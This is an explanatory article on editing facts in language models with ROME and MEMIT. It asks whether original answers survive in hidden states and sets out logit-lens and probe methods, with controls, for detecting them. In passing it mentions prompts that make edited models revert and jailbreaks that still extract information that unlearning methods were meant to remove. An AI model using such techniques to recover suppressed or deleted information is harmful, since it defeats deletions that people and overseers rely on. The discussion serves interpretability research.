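# Original knowledge that remains inside a language model after its weights are edited

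## Recalling, editing and reading out a fact in a language model

Knowledge editing, or model editing, is a set of techniques for changing individual facts in a trained language model without retraining it. For example, a model may complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A typical edit changes a small part of its weights, the numbers set by training, so that it answers "Rome" instead. Paris is the original answer, written o, and Rome is the new answer, written o*. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) later introduced MEMIT, which changes thousands of facts together.

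ROME and MEMIT are both good at making a model give the new answer. But in several later experiments, researchers have found the original answer in the internal computations of edited models, or have recovered it from them. The edit may therefore outweigh the stored fact rather than replace it. This matters for how stable edits are and for whether an edit can be said to change what a model knows. Understanding the experiments requires knowing how an unedited model arrives at "Paris", what ROME and MEMIT change, and how researchers look for an answer that the model no longer gives.

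### From the prompt to the next word

A GPT-style language model processes text as tokens, the pieces into which its software cuts it, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, mostly English words and parts of words, and a rare name such as "Pietro Mennea" breaks into four. For simplicity, suppose each of the five words in "The Eiffel Tower is in" is one token. "Tower" is the last subject token, "is in" expresses the relation, and the model makes its prediction at "in", the last token of the prompt. Researchers write such a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object.

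The model starts by swapping each token for a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and 28 in GPT-J (6 billion), the two models behind much of the early work on editing. Each layer adds two things to each token's vector:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state, the model's vector for one token after layer l. a(l) is the output of that layer's attention block, and m(l) is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward layer. The hidden state after the last layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the blocks added. This running sum is called the residual stream. A block cannot delete what an earlier block added and can at most add a vector that cancels it.

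Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one token to another. Each attention block contains several heads. At "in", a head computes a score for each token up to and including "in", uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up transformed versions of those tokens' vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Because no token can draw on later tokens, the hidden state at "Tower" is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the city, the architect or the height.

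The MLP block works on each token separately:

m = W_out σ(W_in γ(h))

The function γ rescales the incoming vector, and the matrix W_in expands it, typically to four times as many entries. A simple nonlinear function σ is then applied to each entry, and the matrix W_out brings the result back to the original size. ROME and MEMIT change only W_out.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at "in" by an output matrix, W_U, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and "Paris" has the highest probability.

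### How "Paris" gets to the last token

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this route in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly and disabled parts of the computation to see what stopped working. They describe recall as a series of stages.

In the early layers, the MLP blocks add attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the last subject token, regardless of what the prompt asks. To measure this, the researchers multiplied that hidden state by the output matrix, took the 50 tokens with the highest scores and calculated the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark.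 Setting the MLP outputs to zero for ten consecutive early layers cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention blocks cut it by less than 30%.

Information about the relation reaches the last token separately from information about the subject, and in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues found evidence for this using a technique they call attention knockout, which stops the last token from attending to chosen tokens over a run of layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J). Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, while blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the effect occurring in earlier layers.

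The answer itself then seems to pass from "Tower" to "in". In 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, at least one attention block added a vector to the last token whose top-scoring vocabulary item was the token the model then output. MLP blocks did this in 31.3% of prompts. When Geva and colleagues read off the answer at the subject, it ranked on average only about 1,000th in the vocabulary, so the attention heads do more than pass along what is already prominent. In 30.2% of these extraction events in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose weights paired the subject with the answer. On this evidence, part of the fact is stored in attention weights, which neither ROME nor MEMIT changes.

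The method's inventors caution that information may have moved from one token to another in layers before the blocked ones, and that multiplying a hidden state by the output matrix gives only an approximate reading, especially in early layers.

A year earlier, Meng and colleagues had studied the same question with a different procedure, which they named causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts it could complete, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's vectors, which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. In a third run they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its clean value, to see how much of the lost probability returned. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last subject token recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring a run of MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention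 outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall the fact at the last subject token, and they targeted ROME there. Geva and colleagues located the storage lower and across more layers, including the early MLP blocks.

Other architectures may recall facts differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early MLP blocks in GPT-type models, but in models built on Alibaba's Qwen, it located more of the factual recall in attention than in the MLP blocks. The staged account is best read as a description of the GPT models on which it was developed.

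### An MLP matrix as a memory

ROME rests on a particular way of looking at the matrix W_out. Mor Geva and other co-authors had proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that an MLP block works like a lookup table. One can write its output as a sum:

m = Σᵢ cᵢ vᵢ

The coefficient cᵢ is the i-th entry of the long vector that σ outputs, and vᵢ is the i-th column of W_out. The proposal was that each coefficient responds to some pattern in the input text, and that its column makes the tokens that tend to follow that pattern more likely. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this reading, with the same sum, and treats the columns as feature vectors that the input retrieves.

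Meng and colleagues kept the idea but applied it to whole vectors. In ROME, the key k is the whole vector that σ outputs, and the value v is the whole vector that W_out produces from it, so v = W_out k. (These keys are separate from the queries and keys in attention.) If K is a matrix of all the keys the layer has learned and V is a matrix of their values, ROME assumes that W_out is the matrix W that brings WK as close as possible to V in the least-squares sense. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described this model, called a linear associative memory, in 1972. Nobody has shown that training actually solves this least-squares problem, but the assumption makes it possible to insert a new pair using algebra.

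### The ROME update

To edit a model so that it gives Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, the editing method ROME needs a key that represents the Eiffel Tower and a value that makes the model output "Rome".

To compute the key, k*, ROME runs short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" through the model and records the vector after σ at "Tower", in the layer chosen for the edit (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL). The texts begin with different random words, and ROME averages the vectors so that the key does not depend on one context. k* represents only the subject, not the relation.

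Gradient descent optimises the value, v*, while all the model's weights stay frozen. This vector replaces the MLP output at "Tower", and the aim is to make "Rome" as probable as possible after "The Eiffel Tower is in". A second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes the Eiffel Tower as a tower. The search takes at most 20 steps.

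ROME then looks for a new matrix Ŵ that disturbs the old pairs as little as possible while mapping the new key exactly to the new value. In symbols, it minimises ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

W is the old matrix. C = KKᵀ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, which describes the directions keys usually point in and how strongly. K is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 key vectors collected on Wikipedia text. The vector Λ is proportional to the difference between the desired value and the value the old matrix gives.

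Multiplying Ŵ by k* cancels the fraction's denominator and gives v*, as intended. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number k*ᵀC⁻¹k, which is close to zero when k has little in common with k*. The added term is a column times a row, which makes it a matrix of rank one and gives the method its name. The edit takes about two seconds for GPT-2 XL on one graphics card. It sets what one layer outputs for one key and leaves all weights outside that layer's edited matrix unchanged, so it doesn't guarantee that "Paris" is gone.

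### How MEMIT spreads the change

ROME remains effective for about ten successive edits and starts to degrade at around 32. Meng and colleagues developed MEMIT to address this problem. It differs from ROME in how it treats the new facts and in how many layers it changes.

ROME insists that the new key map exactly to the new value. With thousands of new facts MEMIT gives up this demand and minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two objectives, an equality constraint in ROME against a least-squares term in MEMIT, and points out that the looser form is what allows a closed solution for a whole batch. With the new keys stacked in K₁ and the new values in M₁, the change to a matrix W₀ is

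Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = M₁ − W₀K₁

R is the error that the old matrix makes on the new facts. C₀ is again the covariance of existing keys, multiplied by a factor (typically 15,000) that sets how much weight the old associations get relative to the new ones. Because the condition is softer, the edits carry over to rephrased prompts somewhat less well than ROME's when there are few edits.

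MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. Causal tracing on GPT-J pointed to the MLP blocks in layers 3 to 8, and MEMIT edits all six. It first searches for a hidden state z that would make the model answer "Rome" if it replaced the hidden state at "Tower" after layer 8. The edit has to supply the difference between z and the current hidden state. MEMIT changes layer 3 to contribute a sixth of this difference, recomputes the hidden states, changes layer 4 to contribute a fifth of what remains, and continues this way until layer 8 supplies the rest. It recomputes the hidden states after each change because changing one layer alters the keys of all later layers.

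ROME, MEMIT and successors such as AlphaEdit are locate-then-edit methods, which pick out particular MLP weights and change them using a formula.

### Scoring an edit

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that has since become a standard test for edits. Each record pairs a true fact from Wikidata with a false new answer of the same type. They chose false answers because a model often gives a true correction a moderate probability before any edit, which makes the edit look more effective than it is. A false answer starts with a much lower probability than the original one.

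A record for the Eiffel Tower contains the prompt to edit, two paraphrases of it, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the original answer is true, for instance the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées. From these come the three usual scores:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the original one on the edited prompt, P(o*) > P(o).
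- Generalisation, or the paraphrase score, applies the same comparison to the rephrased prompts.
- Locality, which Meng and colleagues call specificity, reverses the comparison on the neighbouring subjects. The Louvre should still be in Paris, so here P(o) has to exceed P(o*).

The published results, in per cent, look like this:

| Model and edit | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
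| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, single edits | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME, single edits | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME, 10,000 edits | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, 10,000 edits | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

These scores are high, but they only measure how often the new answer is more probable than the original one. An edit that leaves "Rome" at 2% and "Paris" at 1% counts as a full success for efficacy, even if the model actually answers with a third word. The ROME paper therefore also reports the average difference between the two probabilities, which for single edits on GPT-2 XL is 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and 62.7 on paraphrases. CounterFact also measures the fluency of longer generated text and its consistency with the new fact.

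All three scores, and the additional ones, measure only the last layer's output. An edited model that has lost every trace of "Paris" in connection with the Eiffel Tower could therefore get the same scores as one that still computes "Paris" in its middle layers and then overrides it.

### Reading an answer out of the middle of the model

Telling such models apart means looking at hidden states, and the simplest instrument for that is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist presented in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*. The model already has a matrix that turns its final hidden state into scores for tokens. The logit lens applies that matrix early, to a hidden state h from an intermediate layer:

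softmax(W_U h)

In practice one normalises h before the multiplication, as the model does after its last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the operation as taking the residual stream at some layer and setting to zero everything the remaining layers would add. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary at that layer.

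In GPT-2, nostalgebraist saw the top-ranked tokens go from nonsense in the earliest layers to words of roughly the right kind, and then to good guesses, often long before the final layer. One can also follow the rank of a single token from layer to layer, and in an edited model the obvious choice is the original answer. If "Paris" climbs to rank 3 in the middle layers at "in" and then falls behind "Rome", the lens will show this even though the output doesn't. Researchers can also apply the matrix to the output of one attention or MLP block to see which tokens that block promotes, as Geva and colleagues did to find where the answer reaches the last token.

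A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear version, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews its many later uses in language research. To look for original answers, a researcher would run an edited model on many prompts, save the hidden states h from one layer, label each with the answer the model gave before the edit, and fit a classifier of the form softmax(Ah + b). The language model's weights stay frozen. If the classifier then predicts the original answers for facts outside its training data, the hidden states carry information about those answers.

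The logit lens and the probe have nearly the same formula, but their matrices come from different sources. The logit lens uses the model's own output matrix, W_U, and requires no training, while a probe's A and b are learned from the researcher's labelled examples. A probe can therefore detect information that the model encodes in a form unlike its output vocabulary, such as the fact that a landmark is in France. But the researcher must list the labels in advance, according to a teaching page by the Bau Lab, David Bau's research group, and a probe's success does not establish that the model uses the information it finds. The logit lens needs no labels, but it reveals only information that aligns with the output matrix, and it gives poor readings in some model families, such as GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

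Belrose and colleagues designed their tuned lens as an intermediate method. For each layer, they train a matrix A and a vector b to translate the hidden state h into the form the final layer would use, then apply the model's output matrix to Ah + b. The training target is the model's own final prediction, so the method needs no human labels.

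## What a weight edit replaces and what it can leave in place

Part of what survives a ROME or MEMIT edit follows from the formulas alone, and the rest depends on which new value the search finds.

### Before the edited layer, nothing changes

A transformer computes its layers in order, so a ROME edit to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL cannot affect the outputs of layers 0 to 17, the first 18 of the model's 48 layers. Given the same prompt, the model computes exactly the same hidden states for every token before and after the edit, up to the point where layer 18 applies W_out. The key at "Tower" is also the same, and only the value that W_out produces from it changes. In GPT-J, Meng and colleagues apply ROME at layer 5 and start MEMIT at layer 3, so fewer layers come before the edit. MEND, which trains an auxiliary network to predict weight changes, edits only the last few layers and so leaves nearly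 all hidden states identical.

The edit doesn't change these upstream states, so a researcher can still read from them whatever was readable before. If the logit lens ranks "Paris" 40th at layer 12 of an edited GPT-2 XL, it also ranks "Paris" 40th at layer 12 of the unedited model, so the reading gives no information about the edit. This holds only while both models process the same text. Once the edited model has written "Rome" and continues from there, its text is different, and the hidden states from that token onwards can differ in any layer.

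The upstream states also flow on into the later layers. The residual stream is a sum, so after the edited layer the hidden state at "Tower" is

h_edited = h_old + (Ŵ − W)k

ROME changes one term of this sum. Everything the earlier attention and MLP blocks added about the Eiffel Tower remains in the sum, unless the change happens to cancel it. In the causal tracing by Meng and colleagues, the state with the largest average effect was at layer 15, before the layer they edit, layer 18. Some of that effect may pass through layer 18's MLP block, so the edit could still intercept it. But if several middle layers each add part of "Paris", as they proposed, replacing the output of one leaves what the others added in place.

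Earlier tokens are almost as well protected from the edit as earlier layers. "Eiffel" comes before "Tower", so the model cannot use "Tower" when it processes "Eiffel" in any layer. The edit affects "Eiffel" only because the same matrix processes every token, and the effect is small if the key at "Eiffel" is not similar to the edited key. In that case, anything the model encodes about Paris at "Eiffel" stays nearly the same in all 48 layers. For some subjects, the model could retrieve the fact at an earlier token like this. Meng and colleagues show a causal trace for "Windows Media Player" in which the word "Windows" triggers the decisive lookup of the manufacturer and the last words of the name hardly matter, though ROME would still make its edit at the last word.

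### Exact replacement at one key

At the edited key itself the situation is quite different. The ROME update is easier to analyse after collecting the covariance terms into one vector, a = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*):

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)aᵀ, with aᵀk* = 1

At k* the old value Wk* cancels completely, which leaves v*.

One can go further and ask whether the edited matrix still determines what the old value was. Suppose the original matrix had been W + waᵀ, for an arbitrary vector w. Its value at k* would have been Wk* + w. With the same target v*, the correction would then have been v* − Wk* − w, and the edited matrix would be

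W + waᵀ + (v* − Wk* − w)aᵀ = W + (v* − Wk*)aᵀ = Ŵ

The two terms in w cancel, so infinitely many original matrices, each with a different old value at k*, lead to the same Ŵ.

For example, suppose the first entry of a value stands for "Paris" and the second for "Rome", and k* and a are both the vector (1, 0). The old value at k* is (4, 0) and the target v* is (0, 6).

```
original W      edited Ŵ      a different original

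 4   2           0   2          -3   2
 0   1           6   1           5   1
```

The edit overwrites the first column. If the original had been the matrix on the right, with an old value of (−3, 5), the edit would have produced the same Ŵ. Someone who has only Ŵ therefore cannot tell whether this layer used to give "Paris" or "Rome" for the key.

This holds for one exact key, however. The original matrix turns a nearby key, (0.8, 0.6), into (4.4, 0.6), and the edited one turns it into (1.2, 5.4). "Rome" now has the larger value, but some "Paris" remains because the second column also contributed to it and the edit did not change that column. A key k receives the full correction only if aᵀk = 1.

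The key of an actual prompt is normally close to k* but not necessarily equal to it, because k* is an average over several random beginnings. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that ROME's original code departs from the published derivation by mixing this averaged key with the key of the bare prompt. It attributes "disabling edits", single edits that make a model collapse, to this mismatch.

Using the averaged key throughout prevents the collapse, but the replacement can be so narrow that it fails on the bare prompt. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports that the facts that had caused collapse had bare-prompt keys far from the averaged key, so the edited matrix did not return the new value for them and the edits often failed. Putting one of the random beginnings back in front of the test prompt raised efficacy on these facts to 100% in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and to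 91% in Llama 2 7B. In these cases the matrix already contained the new value, but the bare prompt did not retrieve it.

### The new value can contain the old one

The algebra shows that the old value disappears if v* is fixed independently of it. But in practice v* is not independent of it. The old value does not appear in the published objective, but ROME's code starts the search at the layer's old output and looks for an offset δ to add to it:

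v* = Wk* + δ, and so Ŵ = W + δaᵀ

The offset δ starts at zero. The code penalises its length and also limits that length to a fixed multiple of the old output's length. In this form, the old value is still a term in the new one, so "Paris" survives unless δ happens to remove it.

In the 2×2 example, δ = (−4, 6) removes "Paris" and gives the target (0, 6). With δ = (0, 9), the target is (4, 9), which becomes the first column of the edited matrix. Both edits replace the value at k* exactly and make "Rome" the stronger entry, but after the second, the layer still outputs as much "Paris" as before.

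MEMIT defines its target hidden state as z = h + δ, where h is the old hidden state at the last subject token, after the last edited layer, and δ is the offset. Meng and colleagues limit the length of δ to three quarters of the length of h in GPT-J and three tenths in GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses a limit of nine tenths for a LLaMA model.

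An offset shorter than the old hidden state h cannot cancel h, even if the offset points in exactly the opposite direction. Under these limits, at least a quarter of h's length must remain along its old direction in GPT-J, and at least 70% in GPT-NeoX, so an edit cannot replace h entirely. But h encodes a great deal about the Eiffel Tower, and if "Paris" accounts for a tenth of its length, an offset within the limits could remove "Paris" and leave the rest.

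*Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) describes the result at each edited layer as a new memory, made up of the original memory plus that layer's share of the offset. Each layer delivers its share only approximately, because MEMIT balances new associations against old ones. For a single edit with key k, the MEMIT update reduces to

Δk = r · q / (1 + q), with q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

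where r is the share requested from that layer and C₀ is the weighted covariance of existing keys. If q is 4, the layer delivers 80% of its share. Later layers partly make up for the shortfall, but no layer makes up for the last one's.

### Raising one score without lowering the other

Whether δ removes "Paris" depends on the objective used to optimize δ. Neither method's objective contains a term for the original answer, so that answer's score affects the objective only through the softmax, which computes each token's probability relative to the scores of all tokens.

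Suppose the unedited model gives "Paris" a score (a logit) of 10 and "Rome" a score of 4. Between the two, "Rome" has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.25%. An edit that adds 9 to the score of "Rome" raises its probability to 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%, while the score of "Paris" stays at 10. Lowering "Paris" from 10 to 1 instead would give the same 95%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

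With a full vocabulary, raising the score of "Rome" is no longer equivalent to lowering the score of "Paris". Raising the new answer far enough puts it above all its competitors at once, while lowering the old answer removes only one of them. If "London" scores 8, "Rome" wins when raised to 13, but if it stays at 4 it loses to "London" however far "Paris" falls.

The gradient of the objective −log P(o*) supports the same conclusion. Its derivative with respect to the new answer's score is −(1 − P(o*)), which is close to −1 at the start. Its derivative with respect to the original answer's score is P(o). If P(o) is 27%, the average in the causal-tracing facts, lowering the original answer's score slightly reduces the loss about a quarter as much as raising the new answer's score by the same amount. This effect shrinks as the new answer becomes more likely, because P(o) falls. ROME stops searching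 when its total loss reaches 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the new answer, and by then lowering the score of "Paris" further would barely reduce the loss.

The search moves a hidden vector in the middle of the model, and one movement may raise the score of "Rome" and lower that of "Paris" together. The original answer's score can therefore fall a long way, although the objective doesn't require it to. The second term of ROME's objective keeps the continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the unedited model's, which if anything favors leaving the subject's old features alone.

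A fall in the original answer's score would not prove removal either. The model rescales its final hidden state before it computes scores. If an edit adds a vector that doubles the length of that state, the rescaling roughly halves the contribution of everything else. The score for "Paris" can then drop from 10 to 5 even though the edit left its component of the state intact. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) describes a similar effect after many successive edits, in which the edited matrices grow until the output of their layers makes up most of the final hidden state. The paper calls this "importance hacking" and describes it as a shortcut by which locate-then-edit methods succeed.

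### Replacement, suppression and survival elsewhere

The formulas thus allow several outcomes, and only measurements can show which one occurs. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) distinguishes between editing that eliminates the earlier knowledge and editing that mainly makes it less accessible under standard prompting. A slightly finer division is useful because the possibilities would have different effects downstream of the edit.

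| Account | Last subject token, just after the edited layers | Last token of the prompt, later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement at the edited site | The original answer is no more readable than other wrong answers of its type | Only the new answer gains support |
| Suppression by a stronger signal | Both answers are readable, with the new one stronger | The original answer still gains support, but less than the new one |
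| Survival in other layers or tokens | The original answer may be gone | The original answer can return, from layers or tokens the edit did not reach |

If the edited layer acts as a linear associative memory, we would expect an edit to replace the original knowledge, and some of the generated text fits this. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model continued a sentence about the island's surroundings with "the stunning Loch Lomond", evidently combining the new location with other things it had learned. But a new v* strictly replaces the original answer only if the earlier layers contributed little of that answer or the offset also cancels their contribution.

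Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that the edit suppresses the original fact. Other research suggests that models can retrieve a fact through several redundant pathways, and that later layers partly compensate when one layer stops working. Changing a fact by editing one layer should therefore be difficult, yet ROME nearly always succeeds. Their explanation is that the edit writes an amplified signal that later layers attend to, while the contributions of later MLP blocks stay broadly the same.

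Under either of the other accounts, the original knowledge could also survive elsewhere in the model. An edit could fully replace the value at "Tower" and still leave "Paris" at "Eiffel", or in a later MLP block that responds to the subject's other features. If so, the original answer should resurface when a prompt shifts the balance towards the unedited sources. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) studies prompts with added text that make an edited model revert. On these prompts, the hidden state at the last token moves back towards the original answer in later layers.

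The accounts also differ about what should happen when something weakens the edit's signal without restoring the old weights. If the edit suppressed the original knowledge, or if that knowledge survives elsewhere, the original answer, "Paris", should return ahead of other plausible answers. If the edit replaced the knowledge, the new answer should fade, but nothing should favour "Paris" over the alternatives. Subtracting the whole update from Ŵ cannot distinguish the accounts, because it restores W, and with it the original answer, under all of them.

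A probe's failure to find information also needs careful interpretation. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025), a classifier could tell the layers of unedited GPT-2 XL apart, but after 2,000 ROME edits it began to fail right after the edited layer because the hidden states had moved to a different region of the space. A probe for "Paris" trained on the unedited model could fail for the same reason, with the information still present in a form the probe cannot detect.

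### How an early edit can override a late readout

The edit changes an early or middle layer at the token "Tower", while the answer comes from the last layer at the token "in", so the edit can affect the answer only through attention. But most of the attention blocks that extract the answer come after the edited layer, so the edit can override the original answer in two different ways.

One way an early edit can change the answer is by changing what later blocks find. An attention head that used to extract "Paris" from the hidden state at "Tower" now extracts "Rome", and no later block computes "Paris". At the last token, it looks as if the edit replaced the original answer, even though upstream states still contain it.

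The other is to outweigh them. Some later blocks still add "Paris" to the last token, drawing on "Eiffel" or on old features that remain at "Tower", while the heads that carry the edited signal add more of "Rome". With the scores used above, the late blocks still bring "Paris" to 10, and the edit brings "Rome" to 13. The edit overrides the original answer only in the sense that "Rome" has the higher total. The late blocks still compute "Paris", so removing a few points from "Rome" can reverse the result.

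Attention allows a mixture of the two. A head's attention weights sum to one, so a token can lose influence without any change to its own hidden state. If a head divides its attention equally between "Eiffel" and "Tower", and the edit raises the score of "Tower" by 3, the weight on "Tower" rises from 50% to 95% and the weight on "Eiffel" falls to 5%. The hidden state of "Eiffel" keeps whatever it encodes about Paris, but the head passes on very little of it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, found that some heads in edited models attend too strongly to the edited subject. They studied this as a cause of errors on other questions, such as the tower's colour, so their results show the shift in attention but not that ordinary edits depend on it.

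## What counts as evidence that the original answer remains

Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, applies the logit lens, and finds "Paris" among the top tokens at some layer. The original fact may have survived the edit, but the model may also promote "Paris" whenever a prompt asks for a city, or the layer may come before the edited weights, where the edited and original models have the same hidden states. The reading therefore needs a comparison before it counts as evidence that the fact survived.

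Researchers make four claims of this kind about edited models, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Claim about the original answer | What else could explain the result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A lens or probe can decode it somewhere in the edited model | The method finds any answer of that type, or the probe has memorised the answers | Wrong answers of the same type; probes tested on unseen subjects |
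| A lens or probe decodes it downstream of the edit more often than in controls | The model guesses the answer from the subject's name | The same layer of the unedited model; subjects the model never knew |
| Changing the state that carries it changes the output | Any change of that size would do the same | Random changes of equal size |
| A method brings it back for facts that played no part in fitting the method | The method teaches the model the answers | The same method on a model that never learned the facts |

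If a probe fails to decode an answer, the answer may still be in the model. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) mentions models treated with RMU, a method that disrupts hidden states on harmful prompts. Probes on these models do not reach high accuracy, yet jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) still extract the information.

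### Twenty guesses at a continent

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, treat a fact as incompletely deleted if the original answer appears in a list of B candidates from the model. One of their methods applies the logit lens at several layers and collects the top k tokens from each. For example, four tokens from each of five layers make a list of 20. They chose this criterion with attackers in mind, since a thief may get several attempts at a password and a harasser can email several possible addresses at once. Someone who has asked a company to delete their work address would also be dissatisfied if it still appeared in a short list.

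This makes sense for a phone number. There are ten million seven-digit numbers, so a list of 20 random ones would contain the right one once in 500,000 cases.

The same list is much weaker evidence if the question is which continent Lake Victoria is in. A model may promote all seven continents in its middle layers simply because the prompt asks for a continent. If it does, and each name is one token, all seven fit in the 20-token list, so "Africa" appears for every subject. If the continents are equally common in the data, a list that always holds the same five contains the original answer in 5/7 of cases (71%). If half the facts have "Europe" as their original answer, a list that always includes "Europe" scores at least 50%.

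Twenty random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary would contain a given answer only 0.04% of the time, so random tokens are far too easy a baseline to beat. A better baseline is a wrong answer of the same type. For edits that change "Africa" to "Asia", the researcher can also count how often "South America" appears. If "Africa" is in 90% of the edited model's lists and "South America" is in 85%, most of that 90% is unrelated to the particular subject. The researcher can also exclude the new answer and rank the six remaining continents. If none of the original fact remains, the original answer should come first in about one edit in six.

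### The unedited model and subjects it never knew

Comparing the edited model with the unedited one shows what the edit changed. Suppose the original answer, "Paris", ranks 3rd at some layer downstream of the edit in the unedited model. If it ranks 5th at that layer in the edited model, the edit has hardly affected whatever produces that ranking. If it falls to 400th, about where other cities rank, little of the original answer can still be read from that layer.

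Even a clear gap between the original answer and other answers of its type may come from guessing. A model can favour "Italy" for "Pietro Mennea" because the name looks Italian, without any stored fact about him, and it would do the same for an invented Italian name. Measuring the gap on subjects about which the model has no stored facts shows how much guessing contributes.

Patil and colleagues kept only facts whose answers the model could produce before the edit, which for GPT-J were 34% of the CounterFact facts with single-token answers. This filter is sensible because an edit can't delete a fact the model never had, but the discarded facts would make a useful comparison group. If the lens found the true answer almost as often after edits to those facts, it would mostly be detecting guesses.

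### What a trained probe can learn for itself

Another problem with probes is that they are trained on labelled answers. The hidden state at "Tower" normally reveals which subject the text is about, so a probe with enough parameters could memorize the answer for each subject, pairing the Eiffel Tower with Paris, Big Ben with London and so on. It would then produce the original answers even if the edits had removed them all from the language model.

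Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

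| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units learned random tags almost as well as real ones. Dropout, the usual way to regularise such probes, did not reliably help. Accuracy can also be misleading when comparing layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because the word itself is easier to recognise from the first layer.

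*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still uses selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy. For original answers, the equivalent control would give each subject a random answer of the right type. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used a similar control for geographical facts, training the probe on each of ten random shuffles of the target values.

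A control can also shuffle labels only within groups. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), success varied with a hidden state's position in the model's written reasoning, so one control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. A probe's advantage over this control can't come from recognising the position. For edited facts, one could shuffle the original answers within each relation, so that the advantage can't come from detecting that the prompt asks for a city.

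Control tasks also have limits. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a method that looked selective by other measures still scored 74.48% on random tags. It questions whether the probe alone produces such a score, as Hewitt and Liang assumed, since the representations may also help with a random task.

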